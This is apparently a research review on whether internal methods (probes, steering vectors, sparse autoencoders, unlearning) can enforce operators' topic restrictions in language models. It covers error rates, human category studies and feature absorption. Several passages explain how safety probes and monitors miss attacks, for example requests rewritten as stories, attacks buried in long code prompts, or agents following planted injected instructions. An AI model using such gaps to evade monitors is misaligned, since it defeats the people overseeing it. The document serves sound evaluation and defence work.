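# Do the concept boundaries inside language models match the topic boundaries operators intend?

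## What is a topic boundary, and how can one be drawn inside a model?

A topic boundary separates the requests a language model should answer from those it should decline because of their subject. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The models behind today's chatbots will discuss almost anything, but many businesses that build on them want them to discuss a narrower range of topics. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues use the term "operators" for companies and individuals who access the model through a programming interface, typically to make a product. Operators may restrict Claude to their core use case. In one of the document's examples, an airline's customer-service assistant must not discuss current weather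 conditions, probably because passengers would take its remarks as a forecast of delays.

Suppose a school sets up an assistant that must teach chemistry and history but must not discuss weapons. One pupil asks how gunpowder changed siege warfare, and another asks why some nitrogen compounds are unstable. Both questions relate to weapons, but the school presumably wants the assistant to answer them. The intended boundary is the line the school has in mind between what the assistant should and should not discuss.

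The school could enforce its rule by filtering the text that enters and leaves the model. It could also act inside the model, either on the numbers the model computes while it reads or on the stored values (the weights) that produce those numbers. Methods that act inside the model work only if it separates weapons from chemistry and history roughly where the school would.

### What the rule is about

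"Must not discuss weapons" can be read in at least three ways, and only the first is strictly a topic rule. It can forbid the subject, so that the model must not answer anything about weapons, including the siege question. It can forbid certain actions, so that the model may explain how explosives work but not give instructions for making them. Or it can depend on the asker's authorisation, so that the model may give a chemistry teacher preparing a safety lecture an answer that it would not give a pupil.

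Schwarz (2026) writes the distinction as a formula in *The Entanglement Wall*, H = h(T, I, C). H is the verdict (harmful or harmless), T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it, and C is the context, including the asker's role, the target and the authorisation. Topic depends only on T, so two requests can share a topic and call for opposite verdicts. For example, one person may analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while another adapts the same program to attack someone.

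Operators rarely separate these readings when they write rules. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the instructions for a guardrail that Amazon sells to operators, gives "Investment Advice" as an example topic and defines it as "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing funds for a return. This definition combines a subject with a set of actions, and it is unclear whether it covers "What is a bond?". Operators have little room to clarify, since they get only 200 characters for the definition and up to five sample phrases. AWS also tells them not to write exceptions into a definition, so the school could not enter "weapons, except in history lessons". A list of restricted topics for minors in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) combines subjects (violence) with actions (dangerous instructions), and also includes manner (religion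 or tragedy "handled insensitively").

Authorisation is the furthest from topic. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published software vulnerability. By default, GPT-5.5 declines or offers a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model writes the exploit for a security professional whom the company has vetted, even though the wording and topic of the request are identical. OpenAI's help page for the programme also describes dual-use security work as abuse when someone does it "without proper authorization".

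### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens and adds its result to the existing list, so the list for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's activation.

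A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many properties of text vary along a line through that space, called a direction, and how far a point lies along the direction measures how strongly the property is present. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates the idea with an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

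Two directions can vary independently if they are at right angles. Otherwise they are entangled, and moving a point along one also moves it along the other. In the same word lists, for example, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "nurse". Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that every property has its own tidy direction, though there is abundant evidence that some do.

However its activation space is arranged, a model computes its activations from its input alone. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states formally that the activations add no information about the right verdict for anyone who already has the whole input, though they may make that information much easier to extract. If a teacher and a pupil type the same words and nothing else in the input distinguishes them, no method inside the model can tell them apart. Askell and colleagues discuss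 a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. The model has no way to check that claim. A boundary that depends on who is authorised therefore needs a check outside the model, such as OpenAI's vetting of accounts. The operator can then apply the result directly or write it into the input.

### Four ways to act on the inside

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, developers collect examples of forbidden and permitted requests, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind for requests that seek help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that now run in Google's public Gemini models. Probes are appealing because they add almost no computation,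 since the model already produces the activations. A probe only flags requests, so the operator has to decide what happens to them.

A steering vector changes the model's behaviour. Researchers often obtain one by comparing activations on examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing, with activations on examples that don't. They then add the difference while the model runs, so that the activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α its strength. Adding a refusal vector on every request makes the model refuse them all. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show that a small model steered this way declined to name two countries that use the euro. They then use a second vector, called a condition vector, to represent a class of requests, and add the refusal vector only when the activation is similar enough to it. This allows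 rules like "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse". With the condition in place, the model answered the euro question, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They label each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. An operator who finds a latent labelled "weapons" can set it to zero, hoping that it covers the topic the label names.

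Unlearning changes the model's weights. Developers usually train the model further on two collections of text, lowering its performance on the material it should forget and maintaining it on the material it should keep. This leaves no separate switch to inspect, so the boundary is wherever the loss of knowledge happens to stop.

### The simplest internal boundary

The internal boundary is the line that such a method actually draws between inputs, and it is easiest to see with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score, written w·x. The system blocks the request if w·x exceeds a threshold t. The points where the score equals t form a flat surface that divides the space into a blocked side and an allowed side. This surface is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent in 4,096.

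In an invented model, each text's activations consist of only two numbers. The first is higher the more the text concerns weapons, and the second is higher the more it asks for practical instructions. The question about gunpowder and sieges is at (3, 0), a question about how to titrate an acid is at (0, 3), and a request for bomb-making instructions is at (3, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0) and threshold 2 uses only the first number, so it blocks the siege question as well as the bomb request. With weights (1, 1) and threshold 4, the scores are 3, 3 and 6, so the probe blocks only the bomb request, as the school wanted.

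Then a pupil pastes in a long essay on artillery, which lands at (5, 0). Its score is 5, so the probe blocks it. A linear probe can't require both ingredients to be present because it adds up the evidence for each, so enough of one makes up for a lack of the other.

A request has many tokens, so the boundary also depends on how a probe combines their scores. The simplest method is to average them. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged scores missed 99% of attack requests placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code, because the code outweighed the few incriminating lines. Probes that used the highest-scoring stretch of text did far better on those prompts, but some also flagged far more harmless long prompts.

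### Counting the errors

Any request is either forbidden or permitted by the operator, and the method either blocks it or lets it through. That gives four counts.

| | The method blocks it | The method lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The operator forbids it | correct block | underblocking |
| The operator permits it | overblocking | correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of forbidden requests that the method blocks, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted requests that it blocks. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, and it is trivial to block everything or nothing. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a detector that identifies clowns by their large red noses, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

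Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about which error is worse. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on innocent requests that look like attacks. With these weights, wrongly flagging an innocent security question counts less than half as much as missing an attack. A company that trains security staff would surely choose different weights, and so get a different internal boundary from the same probe.

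Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden request scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank requests, it can be high even when every threshold the operator would accept is useless. Suppose all forbidden requests score exactly 0.80, and that out of 100 permitted requests, 92 score lower and 8 score higher. The AUROC is 0.92, but an operator who will tolerate only 5 false blocks in 100 has to set the threshold above 0.80, where the monitor catches none of the forbidden requests.

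Something close to this has happened with a real monitor. Gao tested whether activations could predict that an AI agent was about to follow instructions an attacker had planted in its material. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did follow them. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases and so considers the test too small to settle much, but it shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every case at its chosen threshold.

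A threshold's false-block rate also depends on the traffic, so a threshold that suits one population may not suit another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors with thresholds that flagged 1% of one large pool of harmless chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

### When forbidden requests are rare

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose the school's monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-block rate of 2%, and that one request in 1,000 is forbidden. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are forbidden and 99,900 are permitted. The monitor blocks 95 of the forbidden requests and 1,998 of the permitted ones. About 95% of the 2,093 requests it blocks are therefore ones the school wanted answered.

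This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge an alarm by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. The same monitor produces a much larger share of false alarms when forbidden requests are rare than when they are common.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | Share of blocked requests that were permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
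| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |

The top row shows what a researcher sees on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, which is a common design. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also reports how many flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. For the most serious subjects, the lower rows are the realistic ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A school's weapons rule would probably apply more often than that.

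*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be correct, that ratio has to equal the number of negative cases for each positive one. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, the school needs a ratio of 999, and its monitor has 47.5. Raising the detection rate to 100% would only raise the ratio to 50. To reach 999 at its current detection rate, the monitor would need to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to just under 0.1%. Axelsson similarly concluded that whether software for detecting break-ins on computer networks is usable depends far more on its false-positive rate than on its detection rate.

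The chance of a wrongful block also grows over a conversation. If each message carries an independent 2% risk, a pupil who sends 20 harmless messages has a one-in-three chance of having at least one blocked. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, and a pupil writing about the First World War will get more of them than most.

### Four kinds of test

Because errors cluster in this way, the average error rate over ordinary traffic is weak evidence of where the internal boundary lies. To find it, evaluators need to test requests close to the intended boundary, which they can choose in four ways.

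Special cases test whether the block covers the whole forbidden topic. For example, a probe fitted on requests about guns and bombs may let through requests about crossbows or nerve agents, a failure called underblocking.

Nearby topics test for the opposite error. For the school, these would be fireworks, fertiliser, fencing, or the chemistry of oxidisers. The benchmark SELECT also tests nearby topics, though all of its topics are harmless. The cyberattack probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of innocent security questions that resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach worked. The first figure alone would understate, by a factor of nearly ten, how often the probe flags a security student's innocent questions.

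Reworded requests keep their meaning but use slang, a fictional frame or another language. The same probe missed about 9% of short attack requests in plain form and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as parts of a story.

Matched pairs are the most demanding test. Both requests in a pair have the same subject and form, and differ only in the detail that should decide whether the request is allowed. For example, one might ask how a historical bomb worked, which is permitted, and the other how to build one now, which is forbidden. A method that responds only to weapons vocabulary will treat both alike and get one of them wrong. Schwarz assembled 450 such pairs. Matched pairs suit rules about actions, or rules about authorisation when the input states it. They can't test the boundary for a school that wants no talk of weapons, because both requests would be forbidden.

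A method can score the forbidden request above the permitted one in every pair and still have no usable threshold. For example, the forbidden and permitted requests might score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. A threshold that catches both forbidden requests must be below 3, so it also blocks the permitted request that scored 4.

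## How closely do a model's own categories follow human ones?

Methods that act inside a model depend on the distinctions it already draws, so it helps to know how it groups things before training a blocker on it. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the groupings inside language models with ones psychologists collected from people. The human data come from two studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), in which participants rated how good an example of a category each item was. A robin, for instance, is a very typical bird. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories by Shani and colleagues' count, although their breakdown by study adds up to 36.

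### Clusters and categories

Shani and colleagues studied more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, or weights. For each item, they recorded the static embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up before any layer runs. They also put the item into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded its activation at every layer.

Shani and colleagues then grouped the items with k-means, a standard clustering method, and set the number of clusters, k, to the number of human categories. The method places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The clustering did not use the human labels, so any agreement had to come from the way the model arranges words.

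To measure agreement, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information is the amount that an item's cluster reveals about its human category. With four equally common categories, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one an item belongs to. A cluster that always settles the matter is worth 2 bits, and one that always narrows it to two candidates is worth 1. Raw mutual information flatters small clusters, however. If every item had its own cluster, the cluster would reveal the category perfectly without grouping anything. AMI corrects for this:

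AMI = (MI − E) / (M − E)

Here MI is the mutual information, E is its average for random groupings with the same cluster sizes, and M is its value for two identical groupings. The score is therefore 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

Static embeddings had an average adjusted mutual information (AMI) of about 0.45, and activations at each model's best layer reached about 0.55. If 552 items fell into ten equal categories and the mistakes were spread evenly, an AMI of 0.55 would mean that about 22% of the items were in the wrong cluster, not 45%. Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread. A model might merge two neighbouring categories completely and sort the rest almost correctly, which would be worse for an operator who wants to block only one of the two.

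Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, a type of model that builds representations of a whole text and isn't used as a chatbot. Chatbots such as Llama are decoders, which predict the next token. Encoders also did better in a small comparison of models with matched training data. Word2Vec and GloVe, older techniques that give each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best layers of modern models.

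The figures for static embeddings are in some doubt. In a table in the paper's appendix, BERT-large scores only 0.16 to 0.27 on the three datasets, and Llama 3 8B scores below 0.04 on all of them. The paper doesn't explain why these scores are so far below the average of 0.45. The table may contain a mistake, since it lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative. The table doesn't cover the best-layer scores, which matter more for methods that act on activations.

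Agreement with human categories is typically highest in the middle or later layers of the network, and the best layer can change during training. Shani and colleagues measured agreement at 57 checkpoints in the training of one model, OLMo-7B. It rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly while the layer with the highest agreement shifted from 29 to 23. A developer who has found a good layer for a probe may need to look again after further training.

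### The order within a category

Shani and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce typicality, which is how good an example of its category people consider an item to be. They measured how similar each item's list of numbers (such as that for "robin") is to the list for its category's name ("bird"). They compared the items' ranking by similarity with their ranking by human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

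For most models, the correlation between the model's scores and the human raters' was below 0.2. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.2 means that the model and the raters would put a random pair of items in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. BERT-large scored 0.25 to 0.38 with static embeddings, and Word2Vec scored 0.35 to 0.44, but Llama 3.1 8B never got above 0.11.

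Typicality matters for a blocker because the boundary is tested on borderline members. Suppose the school from the earlier example blocks anything whose activation is close enough to "weapon". Most people would probably rank a rifle as the most typical weapon, followed by a crossbow, a catapult, a kitchen knife and a cricket bat. If the model had the same order, the school could set a threshold that blocks the catapult but not the cricket bat. If the two orders barely agree, the cricket bat may be closer to "weapon" than the crossbow, and then no threshold will block the crossbow without also blocking the bat. A high AMI doesn't prevent this, since a model can put most items in the right cluster while ranking them in the wrong order.

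Choosing the layer that separates categories best may make the ranking worse. BERT-large's correlation on Rosch's 1973 items fell from 0.38 with static embeddings to −0.12 at the layer with the highest AMI. Shani and colleagues report the same trade-off across model families, though Llama 3.1 8B's correlations were already low and hardly changed.

The activations may contain information about typicality that these correlations don't detect. The similarity measure uses all of an activation's numbers, including those that track spelling, grammar or how common a word is, whereas a probe can give most of them a weight near zero. The paper also describes the measurement inconsistently. According to the main text, it compares items with the category's name, but according to the table captions, it compares them with the centre of the cluster.

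Research on plausibility judgements suggests that some directions in a model's activations can capture differences in human opinion. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examines how people classify events as probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. People disagree about many events, so the researchers used these directions to predict what share of participants would choose each label. They conclude that the models' representations reflect human judgements of plausibility. However, fitting the prediction requires human votes, so an operator would have to collect similar votes on borderline cases of its own topic.

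Shani and colleagues explain the mismatch by arguing that models compress more than people do. They score a grouping by adding two costs:

L = I(X;C) + β × spread

The first term, I(X;C), is the information that the clusters C carry about which item X is. The second is the spread, the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster, weighted by β. A lower L means a more efficient grouping. The models' clusters scored lower than human categories at every number of clusters tested, and the researchers conclude that people give up efficiency to keep richer meanings. But the models' clusters come from k-means, which works by reducing this spread. A human grouping of the same points will nearly always have more spread, whatever people use their categories for, so the test favours the models' clusters.

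In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) find that language models can develop human-like categories through the same pressure for efficient compression that shapes human ones, although some state-of-the-art models settle on simpler category systems.

### Categories inside categories

An operator who blocks a topic usually means to block its subtopics too. K-means produces a flat list of clusters, so it can't show whether a model places dolphins under cetaceans (the group that includes whales) and cetaceans under mammals.

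A hierarchy can appear in activation space as a sum of directions. In the simplest picture, the vector for a dolphin has one part that all mammals share. A second part, at right angles to the first, separates cetaceans from other mammals, and a third separates dolphins from other cetaceans. A block based only on the mammal part would catch dolphins, bats and horses, while one based only on the cetacean part would not catch bats or horses. Park and colleagues (2025) found roughly this arrangement in the last step of language models, where activations become predictions, but their method works only for single-token concepts.

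Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers and included longer names. They used five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they used eight pairs of an item and its parent category, such as Osaka and Japan, to estimate a linear map. The map approximates how the model gets from its activation for the item to its activation for the parent. Running it backwards from a parent gives a direction for membership, such as "part of Japan".

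The researchers tested the directions in two ways. First, they measured accuracy, the share of new items whose activation lines up best with the direction for the correct parent. Second, they changed the activations and checked the effect on the model's output. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and checked whether the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France". If it does, the direction affects the model's output and isn't just a pattern that an observer can read. They took the test items from branches they had not used to fit the maps. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

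Each cell below gives the accuracy followed by the success rate of the intervention.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.12 |
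| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

Of the five domains, research topics most resemble an operator's list of subjects. Every model has its lowest accuracy on them, and interventions on them rarely work. The largest model also does worse than the smallest on most of the interventions. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind the largest model's predictions may not be linear.

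Sakata and colleagues kept only the items whose parent category the model had picked correctly in a multiple-choice question, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions correctly placed "dolphin" under cetaceans but put it under fish instead of mammals. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. A block on mammals that used these directions would probably miss dolphins, even though the model answered the question about them correctly. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, called absorption, in which the latent for a general concept is inactive on some of its special cases.

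The way developers obtain a direction also matters. Sakata and colleagues tried averaging the activations of a category's members, which is close to how researchers often build steering vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave accuracies of 0.29 to 0.47, compared with 0.52 to 0.93 for their own method. A direction that works for reading may also fail for steering. Maps fitted on one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but interventions with them succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never.

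*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of structure to which words appear near each other in text. That would fit the strong results of Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn from little else. It would also give operators some reason to worry, because words often appear together without belonging to the same category. For example, "siege" and "armistice" occur near the names of weapons but don't name weapons themselves.

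### Where people disagree with each other

Human categories are less firm than a single score suggests. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members.

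Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items that McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked people to categorise. For 324 of them, about two-thirds, between 5% and 95% of people had answered "yes" when asked whether the item belonged to the category. McCloskey and Glucksberg had deliberately included doubtful items, so the share would be lower among things people ordinarily talk about. Typicality ratings from a separate group of students correlated at 0.89 with the proportion of "yes" answers. Hampton takes this as evidence that people mostly decide membership by similarity to an idealised example, and say "yes" when the similarity passes a threshold. A linear probe works similarly, except that its threshold stays fixed.

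The exceptions show that people don't rely on one kind of similarity. Students rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical of fish than their votes on membership would predict, because the animals look like fish but many students knew they aren't. Tomatoes and olives got more votes as fruit than their typicality would predict. Association can also raise typicality, as it did for orange juice as a fruit and eggs as animals. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, people considered an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

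One objection to these studies, raised in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, is that data that seem to show degrees of membership may show only degrees of typicality. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. The objection is persuasive for penguins and anything else with an accepted definition, but less so for bookends, where people gave different yes-or-no answers and no definition settles who was right.

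On such items, a perfect match between model and human categories is undefined. Shani and colleagues' clustering can't represent the disagreement either, since k-means puts each item in exactly one cluster. An operator can remove the ambiguity only by deciding where these items belong. *Categorization*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, attributes to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the view that people who use a category impose a definition on it to suit their goals. A school and a customs office could both block "weapons" but disagree about whether pepper spray counts, and a model's agreement with the average student would not determine which definition it should follow.

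### From everyday nouns to topics

The topics operators want to block tend to be abstract, like violence or investment advice, and models may agree with people even less on these than on concrete categories like furniture. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the kinds of properties, such as social or sensory ones, that people and 21 models list for abstract words. The best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37, while the estimated agreement between groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

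*The One-Word Census* (2026) also examined models' answers rather than their activations. It asked 105 models for one example of each of a range of categories and compared the results with people's first responses. Models and people shared the same top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. The models were also much more uniform. On average, the top answer made up 75% of models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. Orange made up 14% of people's first responses for a fruit but only 3 of 828 model answers. Still, 92% of the models' answers were examples that some person had also given. The models' examples are recognisable members of each category, but from a narrow part of it. A developer who asks a model to write the training examples for a weapons probe could easily get the same few kinds of weapon and miss others, such as crossbows.

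Several features of Shani and colleagues' study limit how far its results apply to a working blocker. The items are mostly everyday nouns, each placed in the same short sentence, while a real request has many words and an intention behind it. The researchers needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the newest chatbots are more capable than any model they tested. Most of the work was in English, but when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did agree more with human categories than smaller ones. They attribute this difference to the smaller amount of training text in those languages.

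The clusters also depend on how many the analyst chooses to make. Shani and colleagues made as many clusters as there were human categories, but the activations don't determine that number. With fewer clusters, fruit and vegetables might merge, and with more, citrus fruit might split from berries. A probe doesn't require this choice, but its developer must choose which examples count as inside the topic.

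## Why do internal features cut across the concepts people name?

Language models represent far more properties of text than an activation has numbers. Researchers call these properties features, and usually assume that each has its own direction. Llama 3.1 8B has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the subjects, names, spellings and styles it can recognise. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

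### More features than dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with two features that share a single number. Suppose the number is +1 for text about archery, −1 for text about tax, and 0 for text about neither. It represents both features correctly unless they occur together and cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one text in 10,000. If the number represented only archery, the model would miss tax in one text in 100. Sharing is therefore better when features are rare.

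In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. The overlap of two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. When d features share m dimensions, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1)).

With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a typical overlap of about 0.015, or an angle of just over 89 degrees. A probe that reads one feature therefore also picks up about 1.5% of any other active feature, an effect called interference. If 100 others are active at equal strength and their contributions have random signs, the total error is around 0.15. If the contributions all had the same sign, the error would be 1.5, which is larger than the feature itself. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. The formula gives the lowest possible overlap, and real models may well have more.

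This kind of overlap results from limited space, and it does least harm between features that seldom occur together. It could make a school's block on weapons affect a subject as remote as knitting. But features can also overlap because words occur together in the training text, as with sieges and weapons. A model might represent those two partly along the same direction even if it had room to separate them. A wider model should have less accidental overlap, but it would still learn from text that links the two. Operators worry mostly about overblocking in neighbouring topics, like military history, and correlation in the text explains that better than a shortage of dimensions does.

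Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether reducing overlap makes it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. They took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 latents and trained it further with a penalty on overlap between the latents' directions. They inserted it in the middle of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. In maths word problems, they replaced the latent for one man's name with the latent for another's, and checked whether the new name appeared in the answer. It did in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and the model's accuracy at maths did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the sum right.

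There is weaker evidence that the rest of the text was disturbed less. The share of the original answer that remained after the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and it fell with both of the milder ones. A person's name doesn't affect the sum, so it is easy to change in isolation. Operators also can't apply the method to an existing model without retraining it.

### How an SAE divides a topic

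Researchers developed SAEs largely to recover features from superposition. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each latent from the activation, and sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the classic design, training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latents' strengths).

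The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents. Nothing in the formula refers to human concepts.

One consequence is feature splitting, in which a general latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find. A school could likewise block separate latents for firearms, explosives and blades, if it knew that it needed to block all three.

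However, a split need not correspond to any division in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that used artificial data drawn from two clusters. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the training objective than the best possible SAE with two latents. The objective can therefore reward an SAE for making fine distinctions that don't exist in the data.

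### How a topic latent comes to miss a subtopic

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stays inactive on some special cases because a narrower latent represents the general concept there instead.

Suppose a model has a direction w₁ for weapons and a direction w₂ for crossbows, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every crossbow is a weapon, so w₂ never appears without w₁. The activation is 0 for text that isn't about weapons, w₁ for text about a rifle, and w₁ + w₂ for text about a crossbow.

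An SAE with one latent for each direction would rebuild all three activations perfectly. For the crossbow, both latents would have a strength of 1, so the sparsity cost would be 2. But the second latent could instead point along the sum of the two directions, scaled to length 1:

(w₁ + w₂) / √2.

At a strength of √2, this latent rebuilds w₁ + w₂ on its own. The penalty falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), provided the weapon latent is inactive. The encoder can keep the weapon latent inactive for the crossbow by computing its strength as (w₁ − w₂)·a, where a is the activation. This gives 1 for the rifle and 1 − 1 = 0 for the crossbow.

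| Text | Activation | Separate latents: weapon, crossbow | Cost | With absorption: weapon, crossbow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Rifle | w₁ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Crossbow | w₁ + w₂ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild every activation exactly, so the sparsity cost decides between them. Training can also get from one to the other gradually. If the crossbow latent takes over a fraction δ of the weapon direction, the cost for a crossbow is

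(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

This penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, from 2 with none to about 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 with full absorption. Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't fix the length of the latents' directions, so the penalty in their version falls further, from 2 to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only one family of solutions and doesn't show that the best SAE overall would absorb features.

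The weapon latent would look excellent to the school because its strongest examples would all be weapons, such as rifles, grenades and swords. But setting it to zero would have no effect on text about crossbows, because it is already zero there. The crossbow latent would still pass the general weapon direction to the rest of the model. The school would not find this problem by checking only examples on which the weapon latent is active, since such examples can reveal a latent's false alarms but not what it misses.

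Absorption also requires the SAE to have a separate latent for the subtopic. The gaps should therefore tend to be in subtopics common enough to have their own latent, and a larger SAE should have more gaps because it has more narrow latents.

### Absorption in trained models

Chanin and colleagues first trained a small SAE on artificial activations made from four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as in the crossbow example. The features were cleanly separated in the data, so the mixing came only from the SAE.

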